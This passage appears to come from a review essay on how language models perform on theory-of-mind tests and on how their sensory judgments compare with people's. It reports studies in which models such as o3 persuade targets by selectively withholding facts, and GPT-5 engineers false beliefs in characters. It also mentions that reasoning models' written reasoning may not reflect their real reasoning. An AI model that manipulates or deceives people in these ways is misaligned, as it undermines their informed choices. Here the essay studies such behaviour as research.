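*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) cites two requirements for a good test of theory of mind. The character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no easier process should lead to the right answer. The marble story meets the first requirement, since Sally is wrong about something the reader knows. It may not meet the second. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test-taker could use a rule like "people look for things where they last saw them" to get the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally.

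In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis had written forty new tasks for the study so that the model could not have memorised them. That year, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks and did better on tests of irony and other non-literal language. Keller and Eisenmann report that critics objected that many of these items came from earlier studies and were probably in GPT-4's training data.

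Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 how easily such success could break down. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, often answered as if she still believed the label. According to Keller and Eisenmann, Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag allows someone to see. The model's errors may therefore have come partly from failing to infer that the character could see the popcorn, rather than from failing to reason about her beliefs.

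Later models do much better on altered stories. De Haan and colleagues wrote a new item for each of Ullman's alterations, because the originals had been public for years. They tested reasoning models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, and a model scored nothing if its reasoning was wrong. The reasoning models handled changes to the wording and the story consistently better. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. They cite earlier work suggesting that the training of reasoning models mostly helps them find answers that the underlying model could already produce some of the time. If that is right, training on human text had already produced whatever ability these stories measure, and later training made it more reliable.

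A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a more sensitive version of the task, which asks how likely the character is to look in each container. Psychologists designed it to detect the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what we know affect our judgement of what others know. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character wrongly believed the object was and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, assigned the right container only 43% when the story did not reveal where the object had gone, and about 77% when it did. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so simple false-belief stories are probably too easy to be an informative test of the newest models.

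### One theory for every situation

A right answer about Sally doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" seriously. In their view, having a theory of mind means having a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Someone who has one uses the same principles in very different situations, and uses them both to predict what people will do and to explain what they have done. Muchovej and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4o for three properties:

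- Coherence: it combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically to predict actions.
- Abstractness: it applies the same principles when the setting changes.
- Consistency: its explanations of actions agree with its own predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues tested coherence in a setting called ContainerWorld. A man called Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside them, and his beliefs about the contents may be wrong. He likes at least one of the fruits. The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of contents, beliefs and desires, 243 in all. Each time, they asked which container Jason would open and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "box" and "basket".

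Jason has a reason to cross the room to the basket only if he thinks it contains something he likes and the box doesn't. The box is the right answer in 85% of cases, so a program that always answered "box" would score 85%. But GPT-4o's answers matched a rule that takes beliefs, desires and distance into account more closely than they matched the "always box" rule or other rules that leave out some of these factors. This suggests that GPT-4o may have a coherent theory of mind, at least in this task.

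To test abstractness, the researchers moved the same problem to a foreign film festival and called this version MovieWorld. A visitor who doesn't speak the local language can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes, but not both, because each lasts two hours. Each is an action film, a romance or both. The visitor has beliefs about the genres and likes at least one of them. The earlier film corresponds to the box and the later one to the basket, so every case in ContainerWorld has an exact counterpart. GPT-4o's answers still fitted the full rule best, but less closely than before, and the next best rule ignored beliefs.

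Muchovej and colleagues then checked how well GPT-4o's answers in one world predicted its answers in the other. If it used the same principles in both, the correlation should be close to 1. It was 0.48 when the model predicted actions. They also told the model what the character did and asked it to infer his beliefs, his desires, or both. The correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 when the model had to infer both together.

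The low figure for desires may partly reflect a lack of evidence about what the character likes. If Jason opens the box next to him and believes that it contains both fruits, an observer learns almost nothing about which fruit he likes and has to rely on what people generally like. Most people like apples, but many dislike romance films, so a sensible person might also give different answers in the two worlds. Muchovej and colleagues don't report how people do. This doesn't explain the figure of 0.48 for actions, because there the model was told what the character liked. Someone may reasonably mind waiting 85 minutes more than walking 50 steps, but presumably not enough to sit through a two-hour film he expects to dislike.

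For consistency, the researchers compared the model's explanations with its own predictions in the same world. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room if he likes only apples and thinks that only the basket contains them. If it then learns that Jason, with those same beliefs about the containers, did cross the room, it should infer that he likes apples. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

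P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here m is the mental state to infer, a is the action, and n is the character's other mental states. In words, a mental state is a good explanation of what we observe if it was likely to begin with and would have made the observation likely. Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's predictions to calculate what it should infer, and its actual inferences did not match. In a more lenient test, they gave GPT-4o its own inference as a premise and checked whether it then predicted the action that the inference was supposed to explain. It did not score perfectly in either world.

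Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences. This seems too strong, since a system could fall short of a perfect score on the lenient test even if its predictions and inferences were closely related. But if someone explained Jason's walk and then predicted that, given their explanation, he would not have walked, they would clearly have misunderstood something.

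The researchers also tested only one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. They predict that other language models will do similarly, because such models have trouble recovering causal models from statistical regularities. They ran the tests in November 2024, and developers have released several generations of models since then.

### Playing against an opponent

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play games in which misjudging another player cost them money. They compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of a language model.

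In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how the player might react to the program's choices. An employee who always does the same thing is easy to exploit. DeepSeek's model worked in only 1.4% of rounds and GPT-4.1 in 4.8%, and both earned far less than people did. GPT-5 worked in 34% of rounds, the same as people. It earned 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was not statistically significantly different from the 0.545 that people earned.

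Sohail and colleagues also asked the other models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. This raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.371 to 0.556, about the same as people's. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned much more with this prompt, even though its predictions were right less than half the time, so the higher scores don't establish that the models could already reason about their opponent and only needed a reminder. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often also earned more, so some of the improvement may have come from no longer shirking in every round.

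The researchers fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices. In one, choices are based only on which options have been rewarded. Another, called fictitious play, also uses the opponent's past choices. A third, called influence play, also accounts for how a player's own choices will affect what the opponent does next. Influence play fit both people and GPT-5 best. Simulations of GPT-5 based on it roughly matched the real model's amount of work and earnings, but changed choices in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for the real GPT-5. Influence play is therefore only a rough description of what GPT-5 was doing.

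The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs of three levels of sophistication. The simplest program doesn't reason about the other player. The next one predicts your move, so if you often play rock, it plays paper, and you should play scissors. The most sophisticated program predicts that you will play scissors and plays rock, so you should play paper. To do well, you have to work out how many steps ahead the program is reasoning and then reason exactly one step further.

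GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas GPT-5 did better. According to the fitted models, GPT-5 mostly reasoned one level above its opponent in all three cases, while people clearly did so only against the simplest program. However, the conditions somewhat favored GPT-5, which received a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had three seconds for each choice and had to remember earlier rounds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have made the comparison stronger.

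These results mostly don't contradict those of Muchovej and colleagues. The model that did well here, GPT-5, reasons before it answers, and GPT-4o does not. Some of the models that did not reason first, such as GPT-4.1, did very badly in the inspection game until the researchers told them to think about the employer. The two studies also measure different abilities. A player can win at rock-paper-scissors by finding the pattern in an opponent's moves and choosing the move that beats the next one. The game doesn't test whether the player could apply the same understanding at a film festival, or explain the opponent's moves in a way that agrees with the player's own predictions. GPT-5 might therefore win these games and still fail a test of consistency. Giving it the same 243 questions in each world would show whether it does.

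### Predicting a belief and changing one

Inferring someone's mental states is different from planning how to change them. Moore and colleagues call the second ability "planning theory of mind" and tested it with a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows everything about the proposals, but the target doesn't. In one scenario, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, while the target prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A would speed up AI development, which the target likes, and that C would make AI less safe. But a persuader who reveals everything will lose, because the target will choose B after learning its advantages.

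In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered anything, and always chose the proposal that best suited its preferences, given what it knew. The persuader could see what the target knew and wanted in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask in the "hidden" condition. Later experiments replaced the program with people, who either played a role with assigned preferences or used their own. The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. The language model was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

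| Target | Target's knowledge and wishes | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned preferences | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own preferences | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 was much better than people at using the target's knowledge and wishes when these were shown on the screen, and much worse when it had to discover them. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Moore and colleagues think this suggests that o3 relies on associations between mental states and behaviour, while people also have a causal model. They add that o3's failure could have other causes, such as difficulty planning several steps ahead or dealing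 with such an unhelpful partner. We can't tell from the 6% alone which of these is responsible.

With human targets, o3 succeeded about half the time in the hidden condition of the role-play experiment, although it asked hardly any questions. Unlike the program, people volunteer what they want, and they may go along with the persuader when two proposals seem equally good to them. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program, given the same information, would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. A model's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that it has worked out what they think. The figures for people with their own preferences are less reliable than the others, because they include only 41 games with o3 and the researchers excluded about two thirds of all the games in that experiment.

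Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested whether models could give characters particular beliefs without conversation, by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. If the goal is for Liam to believe, wrongly, that the clock is in the cupboard, the model can bring Liam into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send Liam out and then take the clock out again. In effect, the model has to play Anne's role in the Sally-Anne test. Some goals are more complicated, such as making Liam believe that Ava believes something false.

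GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters believed, and a model passed only if it answered every question correctly. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Brought about the beliefs |
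|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four models at answering questions about beliefs and the worst at bringing those beliefs about. Ranking the models by their answers alone would have put them in almost the wrong order. GPT-5 was about equally good at both, but not always on the same tasks. In 74 cases it brought about the right beliefs and then failed the corresponding questions. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that such tasks may be easier for models when they require acting, because developers increasingly train models to act as agents.

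They also found that the models' success depended more on the setting than people's did. People did about equally well on logically identical tasks set in a hotel, a hospital and a military base. This may mean that the models lack a single general ability and rely more on associations between words. GPT-4o's far greater trouble in moving from fruit to films also suggests this.

GPT-5's success on these tasks does not show that it would have done better than o3 in the hidden condition of the persuasion game. The characters in Slater and colleagues' tasks do whatever the model tells them and believe what they have witnessed, so the model can work out their beliefs from its own actions without asking. In this respect the tasks are more like the revealed condition, in which o3 also did well.

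### Hints, requests and irony

People spend much more time working out what others mean than planting false beliefs in them. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) tests this skill with items like the following. You ask Betsy how your friend Alex did in a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." The possible answers are that the performance was dull, that Alex sang a song, that Betsy likes talent shows, and that she is in love with Alex. The expected answer is that the performance was dull, because Betsy would probably have said something nice if she had anything nice to say.

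Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on hints, indirect requests, irony and similar phenomena in English and Mandarin Chinese. On short English scenarios written for testing, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got 97% right for both indirect requests and irony. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 93% for indirect requests and 80% for irony.

Cao and colleagues also used dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, with the names changed. Gemini still scored 95% for irony, but its score for remarks that deliberately break a conversational rule, as Betsy's does, fell from 98% to 87%. DeepSeek's fell from 85% to 65%. The average irony score across all eight models fell from 66% to 54%. In a separate set of items, the models only had to decide whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. Gemini got 86% right and DeepSeek 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers switched off the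 models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

When the models got the sitcom dialogue wrong, they were more likely than people to have taken a remark literally. Prompting them to first consider the speaker's mental state reduced the share of their errors that were literal, while a general prompt to think step by step slightly increased it. This suggests that the content of a model's reasoning matters as well as the amount.

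On other tests, models score well below people. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used indirect and playful comments from Chinese websites. Eight models averaged 68.7%, compared with 90.8% for people. The models often recognised that a comment was ironic or playful but misunderstood how the joke worked or what the commenter was trying to do with it. *DRInQ* (2026) tests whether models can work out what a remark implies as the context varies. Most of the twelve models scored around 60%, while people averaged 89%. The models often accepted interpretations that were possible but stronger than the context justified. Reasoning models generally did better than ordinary chat models from the same developers.

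So models sometimes take remarks too literally and sometimes read too much into them. If a visitor says "It's cold in here", an overly literal listener will just agree, while one who reads too much into it may decide that the visitor is complaining about the host. People also make both mistakes, but less often on these tests.

Choosing the right interpretation from a list is also easier than speaking well. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) compares how well models judge whether an utterance suits its context with how well they produce suitable utterances. Many models were substantially better at judging. This gap resembles the one between answering questions about beliefs and getting someone to hold them. It is another reason not to assume that a model with a high score on a multiple-choice test will respond sensibly to a hint.

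### Memorised answers and shortcuts

A model may give the right answer because the item was in its training data. The best protection is to write new items, as Kosinski's assistant and de Haan and colleagues did, or to generate them with a program, as Slater and colleagues did. Translation can also help. Cao and colleagues took short English scenarios from an older published test and adapted them for Chinese readers, changing names, places and idioms. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97% on the English versions and 95% on the Chinese ones, so memorised wording probably explains little of its score, although a model might recognise a familiar plot in another language.

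Writing new items doesn't prevent shortcuts, because a model that follows the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" will pass new stories about marbles and baskets as well as old ones. To detect the rule, researchers need stories in which it gives the wrong answer. Slater and colleagues describe a story in which Beth salts an apple while Charles is elsewhere, then texts him to say so. Charles knows the apple is salty even though he didn't see anyone salt it. Ullman's transparent bag works similarly. The work of Pi and colleagues suggests that a model can still fail such a story for reasons unrelated to beliefs, so it helps to include a version that states the relevant facts about bags or text messages.

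Multiple-choice questions allow a different kind of shortcut, because a model can rule out implausible answers. It can reject the answer that Betsy is announcing her love for Alex without understanding her hint. Researchers can ask the model to explain its choice, but De Haan and colleagues note that reasoning models don't always include their real reasoning in what they write. Making the model act on its answer is a stricter test, because it then has to get Liam out of the room before the clock is taken from the cupboard, and a plausible explanation isn't enough to do that.

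Shortcuts are hardest to rule out when there are many of them. A model trained on an enormous amount of text could have learned thousands of rules about who looks where and who means what, and together they might be enough for any particular set of stories. Consistency tests help because a model that predicts actions with one set of rules and explains them with another will probably give predictions and explanations that conflict somewhere, whereas a single representation of the person would keep them in agreement. So the questions about Jason and his fruit would be worth asking of the newest models, even though those models already do well on the questions about Sally. But perfect consistency still wouldn't show how a model computes its answers.

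## How closely models match human sensory judgments

When a model rates how much orange looks like red, researchers have to judge its answer by how closely it matches people's answers, because people's broad agreement is the only standard available. In the false-belief test about Sally and her marble, by contrast, the story determines where she will look.

### Comparing two patterns

Suppose a person and a model each rate how alike three pairs of colours are, from 0 for completely different to 10 for identical.

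| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 8 | 6 |
| Red and blue | 3 | 2 |
| Orange and blue | 1 | 3 |

The model's numbers differ from the person's, but that may only mean that it uses the scale more cautiously. The order matters more. Both put red and orange first, but they disagree about which pair is the least alike. A common measure of how well two orders agree is Spearman's rank correlation:

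ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Three pairs are very weak evidence, because a model that answered at random would match the person's order one time in six. Twenty colours make 190 pairs, and a random order of that many has almost no chance of matching.

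Comparing patterns in this way is called representational similarity analysis. It works on ratings and on the vectors inside a model, where researchers calculate the distance between each pair of vectors. They don't need to know what the numbers in a vector stand for, because the analysis only compares one pattern of distances with another.

Ratings and vectors can give different results for the same model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested whether models' vectors put a sensory word closer to its synonym than to its opposite, such as "small" closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best, getting 72% of 349 such sets of three words right, where guessing would give 50%. Most models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". Opposites like these are spelled similarly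 and appear in similar sentences, and vectors learned from text reflect how people use words as well as how similar the things are. A model with such vectors might still answer correctly when asked which drinks taste alike.

In an early test in 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words in language models' vectors resembles the way people perceive the colours, according to *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025). Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT models to rate how alike pairs of stimuli are in six domains, including colour, pitch and taste, and found that the ratings correlated with people's in all six. These results show that text contains a good deal of information about how sensations relate to one another. However, correlated ratings can still differ considerably, and most of what people perceive is more complicated than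 a single colour or note.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 ordinary words, using human ratings from two published collections. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. The sixth is interoception, which covers sensations from inside the body such as hunger. For example, a participant might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it, or by moving their torso.

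The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models of the same period, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When asked about sensations and movements, a model would reply that it had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings" in the question. The new wording suits this topic better because it tests a model's knowledge of human experience without raising the question of whether the model has experiences of its own.

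For most of the non-sensory qualities, the models' ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5. The correlations were weaker for the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agrees with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. They found no evidence that the model agreed less well in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory qualities, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4.

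Xu and colleagues also compared whole patterns of ratings. For example, pasta and roses both have a noticeable smell, but people's ratings across all the senses put pasta much closer to noodles than to roses. The GPT models matched people almost as well on the senses as on non-sensory qualities, but much less well on movement. The Google models matched people much less well on both the senses and movement than on non-sensory qualities, with a similar drop for each. The researchers suggest that movement is hard either because people seldom write about which parts of the body they use, or because learning about it requires having a body.

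GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. The image-trained models improved most on features closely tied to vision, such as how easy something is to picture, as would be expected if images helped. The strength of a feature's connection to vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

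This fits the idea that images help, but the models also differed in other ways, and their developers have not published the details. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to individual people on taste, with a standardised gap of 0.05 compared with 2.79. Images are unlikely to explain that improvement, because people's taste ratings are almost unrelated to their visual ratings. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4, so images may have helped these models but are apparently not necessary to get this close to people.

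### Listing properties and rating them

A rating question names the feature to be rated. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead tested which features models mention unprompted. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each noun. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe, a favourite concert or creativity.

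A language model then sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations. Human answers to the same nouns came from an earlier study. For each category, the researchers correlated the share of people's answers in that category with the share of the model's answers across all the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

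No model scored above about 0.37, whereas Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two groups of people would score about 0.97. A second experiment used 236 abstract words and different categories. The models again scored below 0.37, compared with 0.91 for people. The most advanced models named fewer emotions and inner states than people did and gave more verbal associations. Models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, even when they came from different companies.

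The human figures may make the gap look somewhat larger than it is. They compare one group's average with another's, and a single person's answers would match a group average less well. Each model answered ten times, which is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. The first experiment also compared answers to English words with people's answers to the German originals. Most of the gap is probably real, though, because running one model a hundred times instead of ten raised its score only from 0.31 to 0.32, and sorting the answers by hand made hardly any difference.

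Abstract nouns are also a poor test of sensory knowledge, because people can't see or taste things like justice. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53. Two groups of people score above 0.9 on these words too, so a large gap remains, although Chlapanis and colleagues take the models' scores as evidence that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

The same models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, sound, emotion and the speaker's own movement. The best average correlation with human ratings was 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix, so the best models are either fairly close to it or almost at it. The table compares the two tasks for some of the models.

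| Model | Listing properties of abstract nouns | Rating sensory features | Rating movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The sensory scores are much better than one would expect from Xu and colleagues' results with models from 2023, although that study used different words and questions. Models are still weaker on movement, and larger models don't reliably do better on it.

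Gemma 3 4B, a small model, produced lists about as human-like as those of Claude Opus 4.6, but its sensory ratings had no useful relation to people's. So the listing task seems to measure something other than knowledge of the senses, perhaps partly a style of answering. When asked about justice, a person may remember being cheated at cards, while a chatbot is more likely to reply with "fairness" and "law". The model may have learned that being cheated makes people angry, even if its answer leaves this out.

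### Missing knowledge or the wrong answer format

A model can score low because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because the question fails to draw it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, the correlation between the model's pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 before this training to 0.72 after it.

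If "trumpet" wasn't among the training words, a couple of thousand ratings can't have taught the model what a trumpet sounds like. To rate such a word well, the model must already have connected trumpets with sound, and the training presumably taught it to express that connection as a number. Training on Dutch ratings also raised the English score, to 0.58, so the improvement didn't depend on particular English words.

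Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model on questions and answers about the senses, but this helped much less with ratings. On five of the eleven features, including hearing and smell, that version did no better than the original model. Answering questions about sensations and rating them on a scale therefore seem to be partly separate skills, so a poor result on one is weak evidence that a model lacks sensory knowledge.

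Chlapanis and colleagues similarly found that some internal features of two Gemma models tracked people's sensory ratings better than the models' own ratings did. They picked the best match from many candidate features, which makes high correlations easier to find, but the result is another sign that models can contain information that doesn't show up in their answers.

### Telling a text model to "see"

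Researchers can also look for sensory structure by comparing a language model with a model trained only on pictures or sounds. In 2024 Huh and colleagues reported that as language and vision models become more capable, their patterns of similarity become more alike. They argued that this happens because text and pictures reflect the same underlying reality. Wang and colleagues asked whether a prompt could bring a text-only model closer to a vision model without further training.

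The language models, from the Qwen3 family, were trained only on text. The vision model, DINOv2, was trained only on images, and the audio model, BEATs, only on natural sounds. The researchers gave the language models the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and gave the vision model the pictures themselves. They did the same with 975 captioned sound recordings, using the audio model for the recordings.

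To compare two models, they found each item's k nearest neighbours in both and counted how many neighbours the two lists had in common:

alignment = (1/n) Σ |N_text(i) ∩ N_image(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, N_text(i) is the set of k captions closest to caption i in the language model, and N_image(i) is the set of k pictures closest to picture i in the vision model. If k is 10 and the two sets share three items, item i scores 0.3. The alignment is the average score over all items. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because two random sets of ten from about a thousand items rarely overlap.

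The prompt either contained no cue or asked the language model to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. The model then continued the caption for 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over the continuation. The "see" cue increased alignment with the vision model and reduced alignment with the audio model, and the "hear" cue did the opposite.

One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, a dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" cue, it wrote about the rice, the omelette and the toppings, and the nearest neighbours were other foods. The cue sometimes made the results worse. Given a caption for a map of a place on Mars called Suess, the model began writing about whether the name meant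 Dr. Seuss.

Wang and colleagues then tested which part of the continuation was responsible. When they had longer continuations rewritten to remove the sensory words but keep the events, alignment with both sensory models fell. To test whether any visual words would help, they also added ten random visual descriptions to each caption. This lowered alignment, and replacing the captions with random descriptions lowered it further, so the details have to suit the scene to help.

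The effect depends on what the model writes. When the researchers used the model's vectors for only the prompt and caption, without a continuation, the sensory cues reduced alignment. The word "describe" also worked better than "imagine". The model may have learned from text alone what omelettes and beetles look like, and the cue may get it to write this down. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the model forms anything like a mental image.

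The researchers also tested whether the cue was useful in practice. A small vision-language model captioned a set of pictures, and Qwen3 14B answered yes-or-no questions about the pictures from the captions alone. Asking Qwen3 to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78% to 67.14% on 2,334 questions, or about 55 more correct answers. This gain is small, and a model with access to the pictures had already selected what the captions mentioned. The cue did not help with questions about arithmetic or translation.

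### From a vision model to a person

A language model can become more like a vision model without becoming more like a person. The vision model DINOv2 finds regularities in images, but its training doesn't require it to group images as people do. It might group two photographs because their backgrounds are similar, while a person would group them because both show dogs.

Two partial matches also don't add up to a third. Suppose a language model's similarity scores correlate at 0.5 with those of a vision model, and the vision model's correlate at 0.5 with people's. The correlation between the language model and people must then lie in the range

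0.5 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.25 ± 0.75

which runs from −0.5 to 1. The language model might match people perfectly or tend to disagree with them. Only a direct comparison can tell.

Language models matched the audio model BEATs less well than they matched the vision model DINOv2, but versions of BEATs also trained on labels for the recordings matched the language models much better. Wang and colleagues think the original BEATs may have learned low-level patterns such as rhythm and timbre, which are harder to put into words. If so, part of the agreement between text models and sensory models comes from training the sensory models on human categories, and is weaker evidence that text and sensation independently produce similar representations.

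In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, with people. They gave the model definitions of everyday objects, such as something round that glows in the night sky, and took the vector it formed just before naming each object. They then used these vectors to predict which of three objects people had picked as the odd one out.

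The predictions were right 52.41% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement among people limited the achievable accuracy to about 68%. The same vectors predicted an object's category correctly about 91% of the time. They also predicted ratings of object features, such as animals' speed, with a median correlation of 0.82.

The model erred most often when people had chosen by colour or texture. This may show a gap in what can be learned from text, but the test was also a little unfair, because people chose among photographs while the model had only definitions. A definition of a mug doesn't include the fact that the mug in the photograph was bright yellow. It would be fairer to tell the model the colour, or to ask people about the words instead of the pictures.

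### What training on images adds

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on images helps models answer questions about sensations, as it should if text leaves out part of what things look like. They used 1,400 multiple-choice questions, all in words so that text-only models could take part, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder and which way the opening of a 7 points after someone rotates it. In the four cases where they could compare a text model with a version also trained on images, the image-trained version scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average.

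The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people. It fell behind people only on the visual questions, where no model scored above about 61% and people scored 85%. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, it scored 92%, slightly above people's 88%. The models struggled most with rotated symbols, folded shapes and the positions of body parts. These questions test whether someone can work out the result of a movement in space, which is different from knowing how things look. On questions about the attributes of colours, such as how burgundy differs from red, people scored only 66%.

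The models date mostly from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but comparing the models within each pair still helps in judging the value of training on images. Chlapanis and colleagues report a similar result. Qwen3 8B, which trained only on text, scored 0.81 on sensory ratings, while Qwen3-VL 8B, an image-trained model of the same size from the same developer, scored 0.30. This shows that a model trained on images can still be poor at identifying in words which senses a thing appeals to. It doesn't show that training on images does harm, because the two models also differ in other ways.

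The evidence on images is mixed. Xu and colleagues' 2023 models improved most where vision matters most, but the closer comparisons found little or no benefit. One possible reason is that text already contains most of the information needed to answer these questions. Another, suggested by Yang and colleagues, is that image training captures only surface features because it mostly pairs still pictures with captions.

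### People born blind

People blind from birth have also learned about appearances largely without seeing them, and they know a lot about what animals look like. Xie and Alanwar report that in a 2019 study by Kim, Elli and Bedny, blind people's knowledge agreed with that of sighted people on most aspects of appearance but differed on colour. Yang and colleagues add that the blind participants had considerable difficulty sorting animals by colour. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap between Llama 3's vectors and people's judgements was largest for colour, followed by texture and shape.

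The comparison between blind people and text-only models is inexact, because blind people can also learn by touching a cat or hearing a dog, and they learn from far less language. If people find colours hard to learn even with the help of touch and hearing, it isn't surprising that a text-only model does too.

Knowing how colours relate to one another, for example that orange is closer to red than to blue, is different from knowing which things have which colours, for example that flamingos are pink. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight since birth responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do, so they may have learned the first kind of knowledge fairly well. Their difficulty with animals concerns the second kind. Abdou and colleagues' result for language models also concerns relations among colours, whereas Llama 3's errors involved coloured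 objects. Writers constantly relate the few common colour words to one another, but there are thousands of objects, and writers seldom mention a colour that they can expect every reader to know.

### Structure without content

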